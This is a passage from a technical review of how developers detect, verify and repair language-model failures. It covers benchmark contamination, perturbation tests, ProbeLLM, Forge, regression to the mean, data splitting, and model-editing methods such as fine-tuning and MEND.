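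The second indicator was the probability a model assigns to the least likely tokens in a text, which should be higher if the model was trained on that text. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of ANLI stood out as familiar. Their premises come from Wikipedia, so the model may have been trained on the source articles rather than the benchmark. The third indicator supports this reading. OLMo's developers publish their training data, and the researchers searched an earlier version of it for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found about 72% of the premises in those two ANLI rounds but only 21% of the MNLI premises. They found only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses from either benchmark. If familiar text made models robust, the loss of nouns should have hurt performance less on ANLI than on MNLI, but it hurt performance on ANLI much more.

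They also compared questions within each benchmark whose premises the search had found with those whose premises it had not. Of 80 comparisons, seven showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. On average, models scored 0.8 points lower on the questions whose premises had been found. But a model that has seen a premise has not necessarily seen the hypothesis or the label, and the search found too few hypotheses to test that directly. Difficulty may also distort the comparison, because easy questions are probably more likely to recur online. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, therefore recommends matching seen and unseen items by how many reference models answer them correctly.

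The evidence for shortcuts is more direct. The researchers called an MNLI question easy if the classifier that reads only the hypothesis got it right. When they removed nouns, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on the easy questions than on the others. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes "not", "no" and "never", its score fell more on the easy questions. Memory does not explain this reversal. However, the reversal was clear in only three models, and removing nouns lowered GPT-4o's score by 9.2 points more on the easy questions than on the others.

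Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items that no model could have seen. The premises came from Wikipedia text that editors wrote after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote hypotheses for most of them, either in the style of MNLI or with instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items where every label matched the intended answer. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without its cues, and 52 natural pairs from revised Wikipedia articles.

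With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items (62% to 74%) than on the MNLI-style ones (42% to 59%). So a model can keep much of its performance without a question's nouns even if it hasn't memorized the question, provided that the question has MNLI's cues.

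It is less certain how far this explains results on MNLI itself. The classifier that reads only hypotheses scored 65.5% on the new MNLI-style items, so their hypotheses reveal more about the labels than those in the real dataset do. Models also did much better on the cue-free items than on ANLI, so the best-known cues can't be the full explanation. Most items had only one human label, and cue-free hypotheses tended to be longer. The commercial models may have memorised MNLI, since their training data are secret.

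A model can also keep answering correctly after an edit because it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from the yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical question set. Five models kept 64% to 89% of their performance above chance, on a measure that ignores answer bias. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably relied on biomedical knowledge rather than patterns in the questions. Such knowledge is as misleading as a shortcut for a developer who wants to know whether a model reads the evidence.

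### Paraphrases and invented names

Paraphrasing avoids garbled text, and researchers often use it to look for memorised questions. They commonly test it on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write five paraphrases of each question. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) made a wider range of changes, such as adding a persona or breaking the question into smaller ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared a paraphrase with an indirect version that describes people and things without naming them.

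*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia texts with invented ones. The questions about each text changed only to match these replacements.

| Study | Questions and models | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunardi and colleagues | 18,955 MMLU questions, 34 models | 5 paraphrases per question | 28 models did worse, 5 about the same, 1 better |
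| Thakur and colleagues | 500 MMLU questions, 8 models | About 20 rewordings per question | Phi-4 fell from 80.6% on the original wording to 21.4% if every wording had to be right |
| Reddy M and Karmakar | 100 MMLU questions, 6 models | 1 paraphrase and 1 indirect version | Average fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when paraphrased and 54.5% when indirect |
| Tighidet and colleagues | 1,200 questions on 100 texts, 9 models | 10 fictitious versions per question | Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points |

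The second result looks far worse than the rest mainly because it counts a question as correct only if the model gets every wording right. A model that gets each wording right 97% of the time, independently, would get all of 20 wordings right only 54% of the time. Measuring whether a model gets at least one wording right is even less informative on MMLU, because someone guessing at random among four options would do so 99.7% of the time with 20 wordings. These figures show that individual answers are unstable, but a typical rewording lowers the score much less. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), for example, the MMLU score of Gemma3-12B fell from 56.7% to 55.5% under tightly controlled paraphrases and to 54.3% under looser ones.

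Reddy M and Karmakar attribute their score drops to the models' familiarity with the original wording, but that is hard to establish from 100 questions. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, apparently without a human check, and its score rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the test or the scoring. The larger study by Lunardi and colleagues is better evidence that paraphrasing lowers scores, though they had not yet checked their paraphrases by hand. The models' ranking hardly changed.

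A stable score under paraphrase doesn't rule out contamination. According to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on reworded test questions reached GPT-4's level on MMLU and two other benchmarks. A model that has memorised several rewordings of a question may well answer a new one from memory.

Invented names give a cleaner comparison because the text keeps its structure. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for each document so that it would still make sense with new names and numbers. If a document reports 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Fifteen people checked the documents, rules and questions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower.

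Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' failures on these reasoning questions matched the answer to the original version, so the models had not simply recited the old answers. Familiar names seem to help a model reason about a text without supplying the answer directly. Invented names might instead make a text harder to follow, but that should also have hurt performance on questions whose answers stayed the same, and only three of the nine models did significantly worse on those. This control is imperfect because the two groups of questions differ in content.

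The researchers also replaced only some of the names and numbers with fictitious ones. Accuracy fell as the share replaced approached half, then partly recovered as it rose further. In a half-changed document, statements about real people and places can conflict with what the model learned in training. A counterfactual edit that changes one fact about a famous person creates the same conflict. If the model then fails, the cause may be this conflict rather than the model's dependence on that fact.

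### When the edit makes the question harder

A rewritten question can have the same answer as the original but require more work. An indirect version that refers to a person only through an event also tests whether the reader can identify the person. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) gives a more extreme example, replacing the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The puzzle is logically the same, but the reader has to decode it first. Across four kinds of puzzle, such changes lowered performance by 41% to 49% on average. A drop of this size could occur even if the model had never seen the original.

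Some edits may remove information needed to answer the question. The most damaging change Thakur and colleagues tried was breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions, which made models lose 48.9% of their correct answers across three benchmarks. In their published example, the original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, while the first question in the new version is how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it lacked the information. If the new version left out the measurement, Phi-4 was right. A language model had checked that the answer could still be worked out, but the researchers didn't compare its judgements with people's.

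Rewording the options can also make a question easier or harder. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), paraphrasing only the right answers to a set of school science questions raised accuracy by about 8% to 14%, while paraphrasing only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12% to 13%. The paper concludes that many errors reflect wording rather than missing knowledge. But for each right answer, the researchers used the paraphrase that the model scored highest, and choosing the best of several wordings would raise accuracy even for a model that was guessing.

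One way to estimate how much harder a change makes a problem is to give the original and changed versions to people who have seen neither. Researchers did this with Linguistics Olympiad problems whose spelling they had scrambled. According to Papernotes' *LingOly-TOO*, a summary of that work, scores fell by 5.7% for people and by at least 11% for models. The human drop is a rough measure of the added difficulty, so only the rest of the models' drop could come from no longer being able to use memorized answers.

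### Checking a single case

A developer with one wrong answer can't centre the scores or compare averages, but a few checks will catch most of these errors.

The right answer needs checking before and after the edit. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 MMLU questions with the corrections of an earlier team, which had flagged 374 of them (6.25%) for errors. Models did much worse on the flagged questions, as one would expect when the official answer is wrong. A collection of failures will therefore contain a higher share of faulty questions than the benchmark does. After the edit, someone who hasn't seen the original should answer the new question, preferably without knowing the intended answer.

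If the model samples its answers at random, the developer also has to ask more than once. Suppose it answers "drive" to the car-wash question in 8 of 10 trials, and in 4 of 10 after the user's purpose changes to buying a gift card. This difference could be due to chance. If the developer randomly split the 20 answers into two groups of ten, a gap at least that large would appear about 17% of the time. With 32 of 40 and 16 of 40, it would appear less than 0.1% of the time.

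Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extended this kind of test to free text. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measure how similar the original answers are to one another and how similar they are to the answers after the edit. The difference between these two sets of similarities is the size of the effect. If $m$ of $B$ random shuffles produce a difference at least as large, the p-value is

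$$p = \frac{1 + m}{1 + B}.$$

A small value means chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating the question adds no information, so the developer has to rely on token probabilities or further edits.

Several edits are better than one. Thakur and colleagues found that a single rewording exposed only 30% of the questions whose answers were unstable, while five exposed 74% and ten exposed 93%. Even among the correct answers to which models had given the highest probabilities, rewordings overturned 18.5%. But more edits also raise the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 40% with ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold. As a default correction, Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% here.

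Some edits should be controls, which ought to have no effect. Rauba and colleagues gave models questions about patients' risk of heart disease. Changing a patient's name was a control, and changing the cholesterol level enough to alter the recommended treatment was a target edit. In another experiment, they put "Act as" and a role in front of a medical question. The comedian role detectably shifted GPT-4's answers but not those of the smaller Gemma-2-9B, and the reverse was true for the doctor role.

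For the car-wash question, the developer could change the user's name or add blank spaces. The models in *The Wording Effect* lost 11.7% of their correct answers when extra whitespace was the only change. If extra whitespace changes the car-wash answer as often as the gift card does, the developer has no evidence that the model takes the purpose of the trip into account.

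## How do saved failures become a set of repair examples?

A question and a wrong answer are too little to repair a model from. The developer also has to know which model gave the answer, how often it does so, and what might be causing it. For the car-wash question, an invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The full prompt, word for word |
| Output | "Walk" |
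| Verified answer | "Drive", because the car has to be at the car wash |
| Model version | Exact name and release date |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; "walk" in 7 of 10 runs |
| Perturbations tried | Distance deleted: "walk" in 2 of 10 runs. Trip to buy a gift card: "walk" in 7 of 10 |
| Suspected cause | The model decides by distance and ignores the purpose of the trip |

The record of each failure needs to include the model version because a newer model may not make the same error. Huang and colleagues' failure-search system, ProbeLLM, found 16 groups of related errors in GPT-3.5 and only five in GPT-5.2.

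Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Some developers set it to zero, or fix the random seed, so that the model always gives the same answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this brittle because it works only for the exact same model. Repair changes the model, so its single answer can still differ from the old one by luck. Running the same input several times before and after the repair lets the developer compare failure rates.

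The last entry in the record is only a guess. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, borrows terms from medicine to separate guesses from observations. A symptom is visible in the output, like the answer "walk", while a sign appears only under a test, like the fall from 7 to 2 when the distance is removed. A "failure pattern", much the same as a failure mode, is a recurring combination of symptoms and signs, and Beekman treats it as a hypothesis. The developer writes down what the model should have done and a first guess at the cause, chooses tests for that guess, and revises it until one explanation fits many cases. The guess also affects which repair examples to write, because a model that lacks the fact about car washes needs different examples from one that has it but fails to apply it.

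### Failure reports from users

Other people often notice errors that a developer would not think to look for. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) collected short descriptions from ordinary people of how or why a model had gone wrong. Their main example was an image classifier, over 99% accurate, that decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. They showed some of its errors to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and received 163 reports. One worker blamed rimless, reflective glasses. A tool called Deblinder then picked out common phrases and placed similar ones close together on a map, where a developer could look for patterns.

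Reports like these can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it, because they describe only errors. Suppose 20% of the reports mention clear frames. If 20% of all the photographs show clear frames too, the model does no worse on them than on the rest. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{clear frames} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{clear frames})} = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{clear frames})}{P(\text{error})},$$

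so the developer has to know how common clear frames are among all the photographs, including those the model got right. The workers may also be wrong about the cause. Perhaps the people with clear frames all wore them low on the face, and the position confused the model.

Deblinder has a test for each problem. The developer can search the web for new photographs of people with clear frames and count how many the model gets wrong. The developer can also make a counterfactual edit, such as darkening the frames in a photograph, and see whether the output changes. Of the ten practitioners who tried the tool, seven suspected thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark lenses, and four suspected covered eyes. Three were unsure how broad to make a hypothesis, such as whether to write "face is obstructed" or "hair is covering their face".

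Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the classifier with 673 extra images from the web. About half showed people wearing glasses with clear frames, or wearing glasses with their faces covered. The rest showed people without glasses whose faces were covered. These repair examples were new photographs of the kinds the classifier was suspected of getting wrong, rather than the saved failures. For comparison, the researchers added 644 ordinary images of people with and without glasses. The targeted images led to better scores than the ordinary ones at almost every size of the original training set, though extra images of either kind helped less as that set grew. The researchers scored the model on a general test set, so we don't know how many of the errors on clear frames went away.

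### How ProbeLLM searches for failures

ProbeLLM automates this work for language models. It starts by testing a model on questions from an existing benchmark until the model has failed a few. A second model, the generator, then writes new questions in one of two ways. In a broad search, the system groups the questions tried so far, shows the generator a typical one from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic. In a local search, the generator keeps the topic and changes a detail, such as a name. Starting from the car-wash question, a local search might produce a question about a petrol station, while a broad search might produce one about tax law.

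Before each new question, the system has to choose an earlier one to work from. It moves down a tree of past questions, and at each level it scores every candidate $v$ below the current question $u$:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

$N(v)$ is the number of new questions that have come from $v$ or its descendants, and $E(v)$ is how many of them the model got wrong, so the first term is the observed failure rate. The second term is an exploration bonus, weighted by $\beta$, that is larger for candidates the system has hardly tried. The system uses the same rule to choose between broad and local search.

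Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and $N(u)$ is 20. Question A has led to 6 failures in 10 attempts, and question B has led to 1 in 2. A scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, and B scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11. The system picks B despite its lower failure rate because two attempts are weak evidence. If B reaches 3 failures in 6 attempts, its score drops to 0.86 while A's rises to 0.88, so the system goes back to A.

The system needs correct answers to count failures. The generator can search the web and run Python code to work out these answers, and a judge model compares them with the target model's responses. In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 was both generator and judge.

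### From failures to failure modes

ProbeLLM has a language model describe what went wrong in each failure, because comparing only the questions would group failures by topic and put all the chemistry questions together. It then converts each question and its description together into a list of numbers, so that cases with similar errors get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm finds the dense groups and marks isolated cases as noise.

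A language model then writes a description of each group. It receives a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the target model got right. For example, a model might wrongly recommend walking to the petrol station to fill the car's tank, but correctly recommend walking there to buy milk. This pair suggests the error concerns what the car is needed for, and has little to do with petrol stations.

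Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, with 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. Besides MMLU, these covered language understanding (SuperGLUE), short Python programs (MBPP), everyday situations (HellaSwag) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The error rates ran from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on SuperGLUE to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP. A search that aims for errors will naturally find many, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. For four models, the researchers compared the groups with those they got by clustering failures on the original benchmarks:

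| Model | Groups from benchmarks (average size) | Groups from ProbeLLM (average size) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30.3) | 10 (10.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60.3) | 19 (12.6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114.0) | 11 (13.6) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25.0) | 18 (10.6) |

For Llama, both methods put about 240 failures into groups, but ProbeLLM's were spread over nearly five times as many groups. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM finds more varied and more specific weaknesses. This is plausible, but local search produces several variants of the same question, which tend to form a tight group by themselves, so some of the small groups may be near-copies.

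Many failures fit no group. Their share, called the "noise rate", ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the five models with published figures. On Llama 3.1 8B it was 37.0%, compared with 60.9% for an earlier system, AutoDetect. The groups also depend on the clustering algorithm's settings. Among pairs of failures grouped together under at least one setting, the average pair was grouped together under 55% to 82% of settings, depending on the model.

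Five people with computer science backgrounds checked samples of the results. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable, 96.4% unambiguous, and 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They agreed with all of the judge's verdicts. When they saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, so the failures within a group have something recognisable in common.

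### How Forge gets from one failure to many examples

Huang and colleagues then trained models on the failures they found, but a developer with only a handful of cases may want more examples first. One way to get them is to show a failure to a language model and ask for others like it, but in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, Yuan and Qian (2026) warn that this easily produces near-copies, with the same names, structure and reasoning in slightly different words. These add little because they repeat a condition already in the data and don't show where else the error does or doesn't occur.

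The Forge system improves a model's instructions without changing its weights. After each failed attempt, a language model reads the task, the steps taken, the feedback and a list of the failure modes found so far. It then adds the failure to an existing mode, creates a new mode, or rewrites a mode's description so that the failure fits. The description leaves out names and topics, but Forge keeps the failed attempts with it as evidence.

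In one run, an agent working with simulated phone apps had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers on Spotify. It followed five and missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. Later it had to accept all payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, but accepted only two of the ten, again because it read only the first page. Forge recorded both failures as "incomplete paginated search". A generator that starts from this description can write tasks about other apps, which it would be unlikely to do with only the Spotify task as a model.

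For each new example, the generator receives the description, one of the failed attempts, and one of four instructions. Applied to the car wash, they might produce these questions:

| Type | Purpose | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Same requirement in a new setting | I need to fill my tank at a petrol station 50 metres away | Drive |
| Negative | A case where the correction should not apply | I want to buy a gift card at the car wash | Walk |
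| Boundary | One changed condition reverses the answer | I want to wash my car, which is already at the car wash | Walk |
| Stress | Added distractions | I want to wash my car, the weather is lovely and I enjoy walking | Drive |

With only positive examples, the model could learn to answer "drive" every time.

A second agent checks that the answer is right and that the example fits both the failure mode and the instruction. On four benchmarks, Forge accepted 234 of 270 attempts. Yuan and Qian do not report having people check whether the accepted answers were right.

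Another experiment added Forge's components one at a time and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks. Improving the instructions alone scored 64.2. Adding examples based on randomly chosen training items lowered the score to 62.4. Adding failure memory raised it to 68.2, and adding the four types of example raised it to 72.2. The extra examples helped only when they targeted the model's errors. This is only indirect evidence about near-copies, because the comparison used examples based on random items rather than on single failures.

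### Faulty questions

One of Forge's examples may not be a real failure. The question was which actor played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future* and co-hosted a certain Emmy Awards ceremony. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", and the benchmark's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge recorded this as an answer in the wrong form and wrote new questions that explicitly ask for a person's full name. The new questions are fair, but the original, as Yuan and Qian describe it, didn't ask for a full name, so a model that learns to pass it has learned how the benchmark writes names.

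Questions with faulty answers make up a larger share of the failures as models improve. Suppose 60 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and the model matches that answer on half of them. The other 30 count as failures. If the model answers 80% of the 940 sound questions correctly, it fails 188 of them, and the 30 faulty questions make up 14% of all its failures. If it answers 95% correctly, it fails only 47, and the faulty share is 39%. Generated questions have the same problem. About 6.4% of the reference answers in the ProbeLLM check were not clearly correct, which would be 32 in 500. If the model failed 200 of those 500 questions, including all 32 doubtful ones, 16% of its saved failures would be suspect.

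Experts using CommonsenseVIS came across mislabeled questions in CommonsenseQA. Other models' results can help find such questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates how sharply the chance of a right answer to each question rises with a model's overall ability. Many of the questions where it hardly rises turned out to be mislabeled. If strong models miss a saved question as often as weak ones, someone should check the official answer before using it in a repair.

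### Failures that happen by chance

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of runs, and a developer saves the question after one failure. The model has a 40% chance of answering correctly on the next run, even without any repair.

For a whole benchmark, let $p_i$ be the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly. A single run puts the question in the bookmarked set with probability $1-p_i$. The share of saved questions that the unchanged model will get right on a second run is then about

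$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

If a model always answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, always misses 200, and gets the other 200 right 40% of the time, a single run produces about 320 failures, 120 of them on the variable questions. On a second run, the model gets about 48 of those 120 right, so a repair that did nothing would have a reliability of about 48 out of 320, or 15%.

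This is regression to the mean. An unusually low first measurement is partly bad luck, so the second tends to be closer to the average. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) gives the expected change as $(R-1)\,d$ for a score that starts at a distance $d$ from the average, if nothing has really changed. Here $R$ is the repeatability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences rather than noise. In the invented benchmark, $R$ is about 0.78 and the average score is 0.68. A saved question scored 0, so $d$ is −0.68 and the expected change is −0.22 × −0.68, which is again 0.15.

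*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested small models ten times on each of 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Llama 3 8B was always wrong on 906 questions, always right on 524, and inconsistent on the other 570. Its average accuracy was 37% and its single-run repeatability was 0.78, so the rule predicts that it would correctly answer about 8% of the questions it had failed in the previous run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the prediction is about 5%.

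The problem can be much worse with strong models, which have few consistent failures. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6-Sol solved 16 of 25 engineering problems in all three runs, eight in only one or two runs, and one in none. Most of its failures in a typical run were therefore on problems it solved in another run.

Running each question several times before saving it removes many chance failures. A model that is right 40% of the time will be wrong three times in a row in 22% of cases, and ten times in a row in 0.6%. Some chance failures will still get through, so the "before" score should not come from the runs used to select the questions. The developer can run the unchanged model again on all the saved questions and compare the repaired model with those new results, so that bad luck during selection affects neither score.

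Both models need several runs on each question. Cacioli compared single answers from Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1, at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions where one model was right and the other wrong, 83 showed no reliable change over ten runs. This comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise, which is enough for a developer who cares only about the saved questions. To learn whether the model has also improved on other questions, the developer needs enough different questions as well. Giving both models being compared the same questions also helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, matching the questions and averaging the runs lowers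 the smallest difference a developer can reliably detect from about 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

### Splitting the cases before the repair

A random split of the saved cases is inadequate when some are variants of the same question. Suppose there are five variants, and each case has an 80% chance of going into the repair set. For a variant in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the repair set is then 99.8% ($1 - 0.2^4$). A model that had only learned to recognise this question would pass the test.

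The developer should keep each original question and all its paraphrases, perturbations and generated variants together as one family, then sort the families by failure mode and leave a few modes entirely out of the repair. Clustering settings can change the groups, so it is safest to treat two groups as one mode if any reasonable setting merges them. The developer should also leave out some families from the modes being repaired.

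| Set | What it contains | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Most families from the chosen modes | Reliability |
| Validation | Other families from those modes | Which settings to keep |
| Test, same modes | Further families from those modes | Whether the correction reaches new cases of the same error |
| Test, other modes | All families from the modes left out | Whether the model improves on other kinds of error |
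| Nearby successes | Similar questions the model already got right | Whether the correction goes too far |

If the car wash question is in the repair set, the petrol station question belongs in the test for the same failure modes. The gift card question belongs among the nearby successes if the model already answers it correctly.

Yuan and Qian checked whether their generated examples overlapped with the validation and test questions. A language model compared all the examples, and the researchers then inspected a random 10% by hand. Neither check found a question with the same meaning, but questions that only shared a failure mode did not count as matches. Forge's gains are therefore unlikely to come from copied test questions, but they may come largely from new cases of the errors it targeted.

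Large families and groups can also distort the results. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) studied 181 failed attempts by AI agents to fix real Python bugs, 62 of them from a single software project. A method that suited that project could look good overall. Reporting each group's score alongside the total would reveal this.

The failures must be split into a repair set and a test set before anyone studies them for a suspected cause. If the developer reads all the failures, notices that many involve a missing vehicle, and writes repair examples about vehicles, the test cases have influenced the repair and are no longer held out. An automatic system can group the cases, so whoever designs the repair sees only those in the repair set.

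## How do editing and fine-tuning change a model's answers?

A developer with a repair set has to correct the saved answers without disturbing the rest. Most methods that change the weights turn this into a single quantity to minimise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, give a general form, which with slightly different symbols is

$$\min_{\theta'}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_1\big(f_{\theta'}(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{u} L_2\big(f_{\theta'}(\tilde{x}_j),\, f_{\theta}(\tilde{x}_j)\big).$$

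Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the repaired ones. The $x_i$ are the repair examples with intended answers $y_i$, and the $\tilde{x}_j$ are a sample of other inputs, often from Wikipedia. $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for changing the model's behavior on those other inputs.

The repair loss $L_1$ is usually $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$. If the model gives "drive" a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and at 0.95 it is only 0.05. For $L_2$, a common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the old probabilities $p$ with the new ones $q$:

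$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the model used to split 80–20 between "walk" and "drive" on the gift-card question and now splits 50–50, the divergence is 0.19. Like locality, this penalty protects the model's old mistakes as well as its knowledge.

The formula has no term for the petrol station question or the one about the sister who has the car until six. Whether the model's answers to those questions improve depends on how a method changes the weights to fit the repair examples. The formula also doesn't require any near misses. Liu and colleagues object that editing methods push a model towards the new answer without teaching it when that answer is wrong. A random sample of Wikipedia is unlikely to contain anything like the gift-card question.

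### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased, so the developer moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L.$$

The step size $\eta$ is small, and the process repeats. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) used the simplest version of the objective, with $\lambda = 0$, as a baseline. They trained on one corrected example until the new answer was the most probable or they had taken 100 steps. A second baseline added the KL penalty, which requires other inputs to be available during the repair. On two of the models, it did less damage to other text, but fewer of the edits worked.

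A developer can also limit how far any single weight may move, which requires no other inputs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this on one layer of GPT-2 XL, training it on the false statement that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. The model then wrote in response to one prompt that Curie worked with other scientists to develop vaccines, but in response to another that he had discovered radium and radon. Limiting the weights limits the answers only indirectly. Many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the answers, while changes that are too small may correct the answer only for the wording used in training.

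Fine-tuning behaves differently with many examples because the gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its examples. What the gradients have in common remains, and much of what is peculiar to each cancels out. Fine-tuning on varied failures could therefore teach a model to consider what has to be at the destination, but it could just as well teach the model to say "drive" every time if that is the answer in every example.

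### MEND: learning how to edit

The raw gradient from a single example isn't averaged with gradients from other examples, and it tends to overfit. MEND, introduced by Mitchell and colleagues, trains a small second network, called the editor, to turn that gradient into a better weight change.

The obstacle is size. A layer of a large model may contain a matrix $W$ with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, so its gradient has 100 million entries. Even a simple linear editor that read all of them would need about two trillion weights of its own. But the entries are not independent. Let $u$ be the list of numbers entering the layer for one token, so that the output is $Wu$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Raising the weight in row $r$ and column $c$ raises output $r$ in proportion to $u_c$, so the gradient for that weight is $\delta_r u_c$. For the whole matrix,

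$$\nabla_W L = \delta u^\top.$$

A matrix of this form, one column times one row, has rank one. All 100 million entries can be computed from the 20,000 numbers in $\delta$ and $u$. With several tokens, the gradient is a sum of such products.

The editor reads $u$ and $\delta$ and returns new versions, $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. The edited matrix is

$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\, \tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^\top,$$

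where $\alpha$ is a step size that the editor's training also sets. At the start of training, the editor returns its inputs unchanged, so its first edit is an ordinary fine-tuning step apart from some rescaling.

Each round of training needs a question with a new answer, a rewording of it, and an unrelated input. The system computes the gradient on the question, passes it through the editor and applies the resulting edit. It then scores the edited model on the other two inputs:

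$$L_e = -\log p_{\text{edited}}(y'_e \mid x'_e), \qquad L_{loc} = \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big),$$

$$L_{\text{MEND}} = c_e L_e + L_{loc}.$$

Here $x'_e$ is the reworded question. Training adjusts the editor to lower this total without changing the original model. Mitchell and colleagues set $c_e$ to 0.1. Once the editor is trained, a correction takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. To make several corrections at once, the system adds up their separate edits.

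CommonsenseVIS, the interactive system described earlier, uses an editor of this kind on the last two layers of its question-answering model. Its paper, by Wang and colleagues, defines both losses in the same way but prints the total as $-w_e L_e + L_{loc}$. The minus sign is most likely a misprint, because minimising this total would drive the right answer's probability towards zero. Suppose $w_e$ is 0.1 and nothing else has changed, so $L_{loc}$ is 0. If the edited model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the printed total is −0.01, and if it gives 0.01, the total is −0.46, so the worse edit has the lower total. In the original formula, the two totals are 0.01 and 0.46, and the better edit has the lower one.

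$L_e$ uses a rewording, so MEND trains directly for generality, and the quality of the rewordings matters. CommonsenseVIS makes them by translating questions into another language and back, and by applying EDA, a set of simple text changes that includes deleting words at random. If EDA deletes the "not" from "Where would I not want a fox?", the editor learns to make "hen house" the answer to the opposite question.

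The protection is weaker for inputs close to the edit, because the unrelated inputs are chosen at random. When Meng and colleagues used MEND to insert the statement about Curie, the edited model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. Researchers also choose how to balance the losses. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a weight of 1.0, ten times the original, with three unrelated inputs per edit and a small extra penalty on the size of the change.

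### A layer as a store of facts

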